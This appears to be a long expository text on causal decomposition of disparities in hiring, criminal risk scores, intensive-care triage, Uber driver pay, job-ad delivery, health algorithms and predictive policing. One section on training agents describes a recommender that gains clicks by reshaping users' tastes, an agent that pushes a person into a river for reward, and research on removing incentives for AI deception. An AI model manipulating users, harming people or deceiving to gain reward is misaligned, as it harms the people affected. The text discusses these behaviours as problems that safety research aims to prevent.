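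Neural networks are a useful exception because a researcher can run the same network twice and combine the runs, whereas no one can repeat an applicant's education under different conditions. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes running a language model on an input and on a counterfactual version of it, then copying the activity of one layer from the second run into the first. The resulting change in the output is the indirect effect through that layer. The method covers only paths inside the network, so it can't explain why a group's inputs differed.

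### What a predictor inherits and what a cut-off adds

A predictor can reproduce a gap that already exists in the world or create a new one. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate the two, starting with the example of a company whose managers hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The company trains a model on these records, with gender as the only input. The best possible model scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

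Plecko and Bareinboim define the margin complement as the amount that the cut-off adds to a person's score:

margin complement = decision (1 or 0) − score

Rounding changes each man's score by 1 − 0.51 = +0.49 and each woman's by 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. These changes differ by 0.98, so the company added 98 percentage points to the gap by rounding, and the other 2 came from its managers.

Better data would do little to reduce the gap. If the managers had hired 49.9% of women and 50.1% of men, the gap after rounding would still be 100 points. The company also gains little from its cut-off, which agrees with the managers' decisions 51% of the time. A lottery that used each applicant's score as their chance of being hired would agree 50.02% of the time and keep the gap at 2 points.

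By definition, every decision equals a score plus a margin complement, so the same is true of every average, including the counterfactual averages that define direct, indirect and spurious effects. The first theorem therefore splits the gap in decisions into three effects on the score and three on the margin complement. The second theorem shows that the effects on the score equal the effects on the real outcome along each path, so the three score terms are inherited from the real outcome and the other three come from the cut-off.

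This second step depends on strong assumptions. The score must be the true probability of the outcome given all the inputs. The diagram must also fit what Plecko and Bareinboim call the standard fairness model. In that model, group membership may affect the mediators (the variables on indirect paths) but not the confounders, and no unmeasured common cause disturbs the other relationships.

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to keep the paths separate. A firm's managers used to hire 10% of women without a professional certificate and 60% of women with one. For men, the rates were 20% and 70%. Half of the women and 70% of the men have the certificate, so the managers hired 35% of women and 55% of men overall. A model with a cut-off of one half hires everyone with a certificate and no one else, so it hires 50% of women and 70% of men.

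| Points of the gap | Direct | Through the certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the managers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Added by the cut-off | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Gap in the model's decisions | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The cut-off removed the unequal treatment of equally qualified people but doubled the gap that arises through certificates. An auditor who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the model had changed nothing.

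Whether the firm may do this is a legal and moral question. Under the US employment law principle of business necessity, employers may use some characteristics that disadvantage one group if the business needs them. Plecko and Bareinboim propose a weak and a strong version. Under weak necessity, decisions may reproduce the real-world difference along a path, but the cut-off may not add to it. Under strong necessity, the cut-off may add any amount. If business necessity doesn't cover a path, neither the score nor the cut-off may carry an effect along it. The firm with the certificates would pass the strong test but not the weak one.

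### Criminal justice and intensive care

Plecko and Bareinboim applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending within two years. They compared white with non-white defendants and imagined a court ruling that business necessity covered the indirect and spurious paths but not the direct one. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on actual reoffending, but it did have one on the COMPAS score. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for reoffending, and the spurious effects did not differ significantly between the two. Applying a 50% cutoff to the score then contributed markedly to the gap along all three paths.

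The direct effect therefore seems to have come from the tool. A perfect score would have inherited no such effect, so error in the score is a third source of disparity, in addition to inheritance and rounding. However, the comparison relies on the records of reoffending. If police were more likely to catch or charge non-white defendants who reoffended, the records would themselves be biased, and the tool's error would be hard to measure.

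The second application used the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital or stay longer than 10 days, and the half with the highest scores were to remain in the most acute unit. Along the direct path, African-American patients had a lower chance of acute care than white patients, and both the outcome and the cut-off contributed to this gap. The indirect and spurious paths, through factors such as diagnosis, age and chronic illness, gave African-American patients a higher chance. The direct contribution of the cut-off was large for only a small minority of patients, so the hospital could focus on reviewing those cases.

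"Direct" here means only that the effect didn't pass through any variable in the diagram. If the hospital failed to record some aspect of illness that differs by race, its effect would be counted in the direct part, just as the effect of an unmeasured characteristic is counted in the unexplained part of a wage gap.

### Training an agent not to use a path

A model that learns by trial and error can pick up an unwanted objective because some route to reward is open to it. A recommender system that earns reward for clicks can earn more by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues propose closing the route by changing what the agent learns to maximise. They call a part of the environment "delicate" if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Users' preferences are their main example. The agent then maximises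 only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part:

reward(action, tastes(default action))

This is the reward the agent would get from an action if the user's tastes had developed as they would have under a default action. It has the same form as the nested counterfactual for admissions.

Suppose a recommender can show a user a gardening article or a gossip article today, and tomorrow will show whichever the user then likes better. The user clicks on gardening with probability 0.5 and on gossip with probability 0.4. Seeing gossip today would raise the probability of clicking on gossip to 0.8, while seeing gardening would change neither probability.

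| Shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total | Clicks tomorrow if tastes had not changed | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gossip | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An ordinary agent learns to show gossip because it gets 0.2 more clicks in total than gardening, losing 0.1 today but gaining 0.3 through the changed tastes. The path-specific objective leaves out the 0.3, so an agent trained on it shows gardening.

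A path-specific agent can still respond to changes it had no reason to cause. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because its objective would treat the person as still standing there after a push. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

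Removing the incentive doesn't prevent the harm if ordinary behaviour also causes it. If the user had a 0.55 chance of clicking on gossip today, gossip would also be the better choice tomorrow with unchanged tastes. The path-specific totals would then be 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for gossip and 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 for gardening, so the agent would show gossip to get today's clicks, and the user's tastes would shift anyway. Farquhar and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but a good deal of drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some.

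Farquhar and colleagues call an environment stable if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they accept that stability is hard to prove. Designers also need a causal diagram and a way to observe or simulate people's preferences, and they must decide which parts of the world count as delicate. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) analyses the same approach for deception. This means removing the paths in a game that reward an agent for deceiving others, and someone again has to identify those paths in advance.

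Path analysis can also divide the effect of a single past action between other agents and the environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden one of the AI's recommendations. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 54% from the change in the patient's condition. These figures depend on an assumption that the observed history can't confirm, about how chance events would have carried over to the alternative history.

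### Policies that causal fairness rules make worse

Requiring every decision to remove a path-specific effect, rather than only measuring the effect, can lead to worse policies. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what happens when a college must satisfy a causal definition of fairness. They considered decision makers who all want more graduates but differ in how much, if at all, they value admitting more students from an underrepresented group. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, every causal definition they tested led to a policy that was worse for all these decision makers, because another policy with the same number of places would have produced more graduates and a more diverse class. They proved that this happens for almost every possible population under most of the definitions, including path-specific fairness.

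Requiring fairness along the coaching path has the most extreme result, because the college must then admit everyone with the same probability. Each applicant's chance of admission has to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, none of these people can have a higher one, so the average matches only if they all have exactly the same chance. If changing group could turn any test score into any other, these people include everyone in the other group. Every remaining applicant's chance must also equal that group's average, so all applicants have the same chance.

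This depends on how the effects vary between people. If changing race moved every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could set a separate threshold for each group and still satisfy the rule. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, which seems right for test scores. The lottery result also assumes that the rule must hold separately for each combination of race and score. Versions of the rule that compare broader groups don't require a lottery, but their policies are typically still worse for all the decision makers.

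A defender of causal fairness can object that these decision makers care only about graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission through test coaching might accept fewer graduates to prevent it. This position is coherent but harder to defend when the rule also reduces the number of students admitted from the group it was meant to protect. Path-specific effects can still be used for diagnosis. A college could find that coaching accounts for part of its gap and pay for coaching in response.

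### Whether race or gender can be a cause

All of these calculations involve changing someone's race or gender while keeping other things the same. An old slogan among statisticians, "no causation without manipulation", would rule this out because nobody can make the change. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the usual reply, that people can reason about a change they cannot make.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, challenge a more basic assumption of causal diagrams, called modularity, which is that one can alter each causal relationship without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley diagram, this means one can change an applicant's sex, leave the department alone, and still be talking about sex as people know it. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as which subjects people expect women to study, are part of what it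 means to be a woman in a given society. On this view, the arrow from sex to department doesn't connect two separate things, so the direct and indirect effects have no clear meaning.

One response is to study a narrower cause. An experimenter can change the name on a job application, which alters the employer's perception of the applicant but nothing in the applicant's past. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) recommends specifying the kind of change being studied and when it happens. It also notes that a single organisation may not be liable for discrimination along an entire path. Specifying the timing helps determine liability, since an employer can be held responsible for what happens after an application arrives but not for the applicant's schooling.

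In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend the view that race itself can be a cause. They use the analogy of a bird that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. The two explanations are compatible because red is a more general description of the same colour. Mossé and colleagues likewise treat race as a general description of more specific social and natural features. Changing race always means changing some of those features, just as nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. On this view, the failure of modularity is expected and does not prevent causal analysis.

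This defends the claim that race can be a cause, but leaves open how large its effect is. An analyst still has to decide which features make up race and which are its consequences, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this is partly a moral judgement. If department choice is part of what makes up gender, the Berkeley gap has a different cause from the one in the usual diagram, even though every admission rate is the same. The dispute matters less for a predictor that takes gender as an input, because changing that input is well defined whatever gender is. But changing it reveals only the direct effect on the predictor.

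### Diagrams that data cannot confirm

Different causal diagrams can fit the same data. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police records in which people of one race are more often found with drugs. Race might affect drug possession. Or race and some unrecorded factor might both affect whom the police stop, and the unrecorded factor might also affect possession. Then the records would show a link between race and drugs even if none existed in the population. Only the first explanation contains a causal path from race to drug possession, but no analysis of the records alone can tell the two apart. Pan and colleagues deal with a milder form of the problem, in which the data show that two variables are related but not which one affects the other. They include every path that some consistent choice of directions would allow.

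Even with the right diagram, averages can hide what happens to individuals. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, consider a drug that acts on health both directly and through its toxicity. Imagine two equally large groups of patients, with health scored as 1 or 0:

| | Without the drug | With the drug, toxicity unchanged | With the drug and its toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
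| First group | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The drug has no overall effect on any patient, but its direct effect harms the first group and the change in toxicity harms the second. The average direct and indirect effects are both zero, so an analysis of averages would miss both harms. Nobody can observe the same patient in two of these columns, so even a randomised trial can't establish the exact share of patients harmed along each path. Yan and colleagues therefore calculate the highest and lowest shares consistent with the data, and use information about each patient to narrow the range.

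Analysts can treat doubts about hidden confounders in a similar way. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) combines a measure of path-specific harm with sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when the assumptions change. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) bounds the direct effect of age on the COMPAS score between −0.004 and 0.098. The range is mostly positive but includes zero, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. The same paper found evidence of racial bias through a spurious path, whereas Plecko and Bareinboim found a direct effect of race. The two could both be present, but an auditor would look for the spurious effect in how race is linked to other characteristics of defendants, and for the direct effect in the tool.

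## Observational studies of gig pay, job advertising, health care and policing

Researchers can choose between causal diagrams more easily when they know the rules by which a system turns inputs into outcomes. Cook and colleagues had this advantage when they studied Uber drivers' pay. Uber used a simple public formula, which the researchers could apply to the company's records of about 740 million trips. Their study is observational, meaning they analysed what had happened without changing anything.

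### How a gender-blind formula can pay men more

During the study period, January 2015 to March 2017, Uber paid drivers a base fare for each trip plus a rate per minute and a rate per mile. In Chicago in 2017 these were $1.70, $0.20 and $0.95. A "surge" multiplier raised them when demand was high, and drivers could also earn bonuses, for example by completing a set number of trips in a week. Gender, seniority and negotiation played no part in the formula, and the software that matched riders with drivers ignored gender too. A driver's hourly pay therefore came to

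60 × [surge × (base fare + pay for miles + pay for minutes) + bonuses] ÷ (minutes waiting + minutes driving to the rider + minutes on the trip)

Drivers influence almost everything in this formula through where, when and how they drive. Suppose a driver waits 8 minutes for a request, drives half a mile to the rider and then takes the rider 5 miles, with no surge or bonus. At 20 miles an hour, the trip pays $9.45 and the whole cycle takes 24.5 minutes, so the driver makes $23.14 an hour. At 22 miles an hour, the trip pays 27 cents less because it takes fewer minutes, but the driver is free a minute and a half sooner and makes $23.94 an hour.

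The data covered almost 1.9 million drivers in 196 US cities, 27% of them women. Men earned nearly 50% more per week, mainly because they worked longer hours. They also averaged $21.28 an hour before costs, compared with $20.04 for women. The hourly gap was roughly 7% in regressions.

### Accounting for the gap

In a summary on Uber's website, Cook and colleagues attribute a third of the gap to experience, half to men driving 2.2% faster, and the rest to men driving in places with higher surge pricing and shorter waits. In the paper, the shares are 36% for experience, 48% for speed and 28% for location. The time of week contributes −7%, which means that women's choice of hours slightly narrowed the gap after adjusting for the other factors.

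These shares come from Chicago because an hour-by-hour analysis of national data would have needed too much computing power. The gap in Chicago was only 3.6% when measured by the hour. After adjusting for all four factors, Cook and colleagues found that men earned 0.2% *less* than women, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Adding the factors to a regression one at a time would have made each share depend on the order, as in the deadline example. Cook and colleagues avoided this with a method devised by the economist Jonah Gelbach. It takes the average difference between men and women in each factor and multiplies it by what that factor earns in the full regression. In effect this is the explained part of an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, with a single pay rule estimated for everyone. The paper's regressions also make it possible to work out what the shares would have been if each factor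 had gone in first or last:

| Share of the Chicago gap | Added first | Added last | Gelbach's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 61% | 35% | 36% |
| Speed | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| Place and time of week | 38% | 10% | 21% |

Gelbach's method attributes a larger share of the gap to speed than either of the other columns does. It counts the whole difference in average speed, about 4%, which partly reflects where and when men drive. The 2.2% figure compares men and women with the same experience driving in the same area at the same hour. Since 1% more speed goes with about 0.45% more pay, a 2.2% difference is worth about 1% of pay, or 28% of the Chicago gap. The popular claim that a 2.2% difference in speed explains half the gap therefore combines figures from two different comparisons.

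Drivers earn more with experience because they learn which areas and which requests pay best. Those with more than 2,500 trips earned 14% more per hour than those in their first 100 trips. Men and women learned at the same rate per trip, but men drove more each week and were less likely to quit. About 65% of men and 77% of women had stopped driving within six months. Some of the 14% reflects differences between drivers who stay and those who quit, since the learning curve flattens by about a third when each driver is compared only with their own earlier record.

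Results in other cities were similar but less clear-cut. In San Francisco the gap was 9.8% before the adjustments and 1.65% after all of them. Cook and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to unusually large weekly bonuses. In Houston, women earned slightly more than men after the adjustments.

### What the study ruled out

Riders see a driver's name and photograph and can cancel, so prejudiced riders could have lowered women's pay even if the pay formula was neutral. Adjusting for cancellations by riders and drivers only changed the Chicago gap from 3.56% to 3.55%. In the January 2018 version of the paper, Cook and colleagues also report that riders gave male and female drivers statistically indistinguishable average ratings.

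Many professions pay more per hour to people who work long weeks. Uber drivers who work more hours also earn more per hour, but only because they have completed more trips. Among equally experienced drivers, the thirtieth hour of the week pays a few percent less than the first twenty. Higher costs are unlikely to cancel out men's earnings advantage. Men's costs per hour would have to be about 11% higher than women's, and on average men drove more fuel-efficient cars.

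The absence of an unexplained gap is weak evidence of fairness, as with the lending model that never receives gender. Still, the result shows, as few studies of pay can, that the researchers missed little of importance. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites the study as evidence that gender influences the wages platforms set. Gender does so only indirectly, through differences in how much, where and how fast men and women drive.

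Uber had an interest in this conclusion, and three of the five researchers had ties to the company. Cody Cook and Jonathan Hall worked there, and John List gave both Uber and the University of Chicago as affiliations. The other two, Rebecca Diamond and Paul Oyer, were at Stanford. The paper passed peer review and appeared in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2021, but outsiders can't easily repeat its analysis of Uber's private records. The ties are more worrying for the interpretation than for the arithmetic, which follows from a public formula.

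### Objections to calling it preference

Cook and colleagues describe the difference in speed as mainly a preference that "happens to have a productive value on Uber". They point out that drivers barely speed up with experience, whereas drivers chasing the reward would. Men also drive faster than women when nobody is paying them. In a national travel survey, they drove nearly 8% faster than women in the same vehicle on the same day.

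That is good evidence about why men drive faster, but it doesn't explain why speed should raise pay. A columnist in the Star Tribune objected that Uber chooses to reward speed, and that passengers may not want to pay drivers for taking more risk. The columnist also wrongly claimed that the researchers had not compared ratings by gender. They had, and they found that passengers rate faster drivers very slightly higher. But ratings are a poor measure of safety, because few passengers experience a crash.

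The pay formula shows how much depends on this choice. Here is the same 5-mile trip under Uber's Chicago rates and under invented rates that put more weight on time:

| Rates (base fare $1.70) | Hourly pay at 20 mph | Hourly pay at 22 mph |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 per minute, $0.95 per mile | $23.14 | $23.94 |
| $0.42 per minute, $0.28 per mile | $23.02 | $23.03 |

Under the second set of rates, men could drive as fast as before and gain almost nothing from it. The part of the pay gap due to speed therefore depends on both drivers' habits and the pay rule, and calling it a difference in preferences attributes all of it to the drivers. Uber might have good reasons to keep its rates, since drivers paid mostly by the minute would have less reason to finish a trip quickly. But Harvard D3's *Should Uber modify its driver compensation algorithm* argues in legal terms that such a pay rule needs a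 justification strong enough to outweigh equal pay.

The word "preference" describes drivers' choice of location even less well. Drivers tend to work near home, and they tend to earn less in Chicago neighbourhoods with more female residents. Cook and colleagues find that women avoid areas with more crime or more bars, after accounting for where drivers live. In a second decomposition, home location accounts for 20% of the gap, and avoiding crime and bars for 29%. A woman who turns down well-paid late-night work because she fears drunk passengers is making a choice, but a man doing the same work may not face the same danger.

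The published abstract makes some allowance for this. Cook and colleagues changed "preferences over where to work" in the 2018 paper to "preferences and constraints" in 2021. They had already warned that the shares are correlations and don't show how much the gap would shrink if women drove faster or gained more experience. For instance, if many more drivers worked in the best-paid areas, they would wait longer for trips and the advantage of working there would shrink.

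### Uber's later pay system

Uber no longer pays by this formula in many places. It announced upfront pricing in the United States in July 2022, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers protest Uber’s black box fare system*. UK drivers used to receive a fixed share of each fare, at first 80% and later 75%. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber replaced this in early 2023 with "dynamic" pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

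Binns and colleagues could not ask Uber for its records, so they used data protection law. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for gig workers, helped 258 drivers to request their personal data, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
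| Hourly pay after inflation, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay after inflation, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but its median share rose to 29%, and Uber took more than half of some fares. It tended to take the largest shares of the most expensive trips. This helps explain how the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38% from the years before February 2022 even though its average share stayed the same. Of the 114 drivers with data for the whole two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

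Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became harder to predict. They trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and negative scores are worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Models trained on much older trips still did well, with one trained on 2017 scoring 0.79 on 2023 and one trained on 2019 scoring 0.83 on 2024. So the −54 probably has more to do with something odd about the 2022 data or model than with a complete break in how Uber pays. One field in the records did change its meaning in February 2022.

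Other factors could also explain the fall in pay. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would make everyone wait longer for work under any pay formula. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Their volunteers may also have had more grievances than most drivers. The researchers worked with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, just as Cook and colleagues worked with Uber.

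Worker Info Exchange International has since filed a case in Amsterdam over Uber's dynamic pay on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, claiming that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The claimants also allege breaches of privacy law (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

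These findings do not show whether women now earn more or less than men on Uber. Only 4% of the drivers in the UK study, about ten people, were women, and Binns and colleagues did not compare drivers by gender. But the argument that cleared the old formula no longer applies. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on preferences and behaviour. Such a system could treat men and women differently without recording gender, if it responds to habits that differ between them.

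### Job adverts that reached fewer women

Online advertising was already opaque when Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advert for careers in science and technology that ran on Facebook in 191 countries. *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) reports that over 20% more men than women saw the advert, although the advertiser had asked Facebook to show it to both.

Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so it is unlikely that Facebook's software had learned that women were less interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also did not find that the skew towards men was greater in countries where women have fewer opportunities at work. Facebook sells each viewing in an auction, and its suggested bids showed that women cost more to reach. Advertisers compete hardest for younger women, whom they value as customers.

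If a careers service bids 5 cents to reach anyone, while shops bid 4 cents to reach a man and 6 cents to reach a woman, the careers advert reaches only men, although no advertiser intended to keep women from seeing it. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore attributed the outcome to the environment, specifically to the other advertisers' bids. They found similar price differences on other large advertising platforms.

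A rival explanation is that Facebook's model also contributed. This kind of auction takes account of bids, but it also favours adverts that the platform predicts a user will respond to. Lambrecht and Tucker could see the prices but not these predictions. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this explanation in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by buying adverts with the same budget and target audience but different content, so any difference in who saw them had to involve the content. The audience was 90% male for adverts for lumber jobs and 85% female for adverts for supermarket cashier jobs.

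Early viewers might still have caused this by clicking on some adverts more than others. To check, the researchers made the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery was skewed in much the same way, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images automatically and choosing an audience on that basis. The same study found that adverts with larger budgets reached a higher proportion of women, which also supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation. Prices and predictions both skew delivery, but the observational study had found only the effect of prices, because only that effect could be seen in public data.

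*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann, tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why a platform shows some job adverts to more men and others to more women. It paired adverts for jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivering pizzas for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Facebook's delivery followed the existing workforces, a skew that qualifications can't explain, whereas LinkedIn's showed no such skew. Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US government to change how it delivers housing adverts. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's delivery of job adverts discriminated by gender.

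### A health care model that predicted the wrong thing

Hospitals in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied one such system in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The system gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically offered the programme to those in the top 3%. The model did not receive data on patients' race.

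The researchers compared about 6,000 Black patients with 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. They were also sicker by other measures, such as blood pressure and diabetes severity. If equally sick patients had had equal priority, the share of patients above the threshold who were Black would have risen from 18% to 47%.

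Obermeyer and colleagues could check whether a badly fitted model caused this gap because they knew the developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care. They found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the model predicted cost well. It was a poor guide to need because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients. A Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses.

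This locates the cause in the training data, specifically the label. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this by training new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model's developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the bias and worked with the researchers on a label that reduced it. The researchers had unusual access to the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later health.

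In a commentary published alongside the study, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin instead emphasized the unequal health care that produced the costs. Poorer patients find it harder to take time off work or travel to a clinic, and Black patients have reasons to distrust doctors. On this reading, the label only reproduced an older injustice in the software. Both readings fit the evidence, because the harm needed both causes. Equal spending would have made cost a much better stand-in for need, and a better label would have made unequal spending distort the scores much less. The label is easier to change, but changing it would leave the unequal spending in place.

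The label was not a mistake if the hospital runs the programme mainly to save money, because it then has reason to look for expensive patients. In that case the complaint is about the hospital's objective, and no study of the model's accuracy could settle it. Even a label based on illness depends on diagnoses, so it would miss conditions that doctors had never recorded in patients who rarely saw them.

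### Police records that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac asked what would happen if those records reflected where police had patrolled as well as where crime had occurred. They chose drug offences in Oakland, California, because a national health survey gave them an estimate of drug use that was independent of police records. They combined the survey with the city's demographics and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But drug arrests were about 200 times more common in a few largely non-white and low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

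Lum and Isaac then fed the arrest records into a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white ones. When they assumed that extra patrols would turn up 20% more crimes in the targeted areas, its predictions became increasingly concentrated there.

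Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues explained this mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either discovers a crime on 10% of days. Past records list 70 crimes in the first district and 30 in the second, perhaps because more officers used to work in the first. Each day the police send their one patrol to a district with a probability equal to its share of the records. Over the next 1,000 days, the patrol can expect to spend 700 days in the first district and find 70 crimes, and 300 days in the second and find 30. The new records match the old ones, so the software appears accurate, and the original imbalance has no tendency to disappear.

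A small real difference in crime between the districts makes the imbalance worse. If the patrol finds crimes on 11% of days in the first district and 10% in the second, it will discover about 77 and 30 crimes, which raises the first district's share of discovered crimes and sends more patrols there. Ensign and colleagues showed that in the long run nearly all the patrols go to the first district, although it has only slightly more crime. The cause is a feedback loop between the data and the environment, and collecting more data in the same way only reinforces it.

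Their correction gives less weight to crimes found where patrols were already likely to be. In the first example, the software would count each crime in the first district with a probability of 30% and each one in the second with a probability of 70%. That adds 21 crimes to each district's record, so the records move towards the districts' equal crime rates. The calculation requires knowing how the patrols were assigned.

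Supporters of PredPol reasonably objected that it worked mainly from burglaries and car thefts reported by victims, not from drug arrests. Victims report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, and Ensign and colleagues agree that the reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it if the software also learns from crimes that patrols discover. But Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova showed in a 2021 simulation based on Bogotá that, even without a feedback loop, software trained only on victims' reports sends too few patrols to districts where victims report a smaller share of crimes.

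P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of the predictive policing company PredPol, and colleagues also reported a trial in Los Angeles, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). The racial mix of people arrested was about the same on days when officers followed the algorithm as on days when they followed maps drawn by human analysts. This is evidence that the algorithm added little bias of its own over a short period. But the analysts also worked from police records, so the trial could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared.

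### When the rules are unknown

Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose pay held up after Uber introduced dynamic pricing tended to accept a larger share of the trips they were offered. Several drivers suspected that the software penalizes refusals by sending fewer or worse offers. If so, accepting more trips would raise a driver's pay. But it is just as possible that some drivers get better offers for other reasons, such as where they live, and accept more because the offers are worth taking. The records would show the same pattern, but a driver who started accepting every trip would gain nothing and might lose money.

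Collecting more trips would not help much, because every new trip would come from the same unknown rule. Predicting pay more accurately would not help much either. A model trained and tested on 2024 trips scored 0.89, but that score does not show whether Uber's software uses a driver's history or only factors correlated with it. The old formula avoided this problem because anyone could read in it that refusing a trip had no direct effect on the pay for the next one.

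Researchers who don't have a system's rules can also attribute a harm to the wrong part of the system. If Obermeyer and colleagues had seen only the risk scores and the patients' illnesses, they could not have known whether the label was poor or the model had fitted a good label badly. Developers would fix a poor label by choosing a new one, and a bad fit by improving the model. An outsider who can't obtain the rules has to change an input and see how the output changes, as Ali and colleagues did with their transparent pictures.

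## Field experiments and simulations that change one part of a system

Economists changed inputs and observed the outputs long before they had algorithms to study. In a correspondence study, they send employers fictitious job applications that differ only in the name and the race or gender it suggests. Because the résumés are otherwise identical, these studies miss any effect that discrimination earlier in life had on what real applicants can put on theirs. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) introduced an experiment, the iterated audit, to measure this as well.

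### Direct and systemic discrimination

Direct discrimination happens when a decision-maker treats two people differently because of their group, although everything else the decision-maker sees about them is the same. Systemic discrimination is the gap that arises in one decision because direct discrimination in other decisions has changed people's records, references or skills. Total discrimination is the sum of the two, measured among people who were equally qualified at a starting point the researcher chooses.

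The formula is a version of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Let A(c, r) again be the average outcome of people with group c's characteristics under group r's rule:

A(white, white) − A(Black, Black) = [A(white, white) − A(white, Black)] + [A(white, Black) − A(Black, Black)]

The left-hand bracket is direct discrimination and the right-hand bracket is systemic discrimination. In an ordinary decomposition, the right-hand bracket would be the "explained" part, with no account of why the characteristics differ. Here everyone was equally qualified at the start, so the difference in characteristics must have arisen since then.

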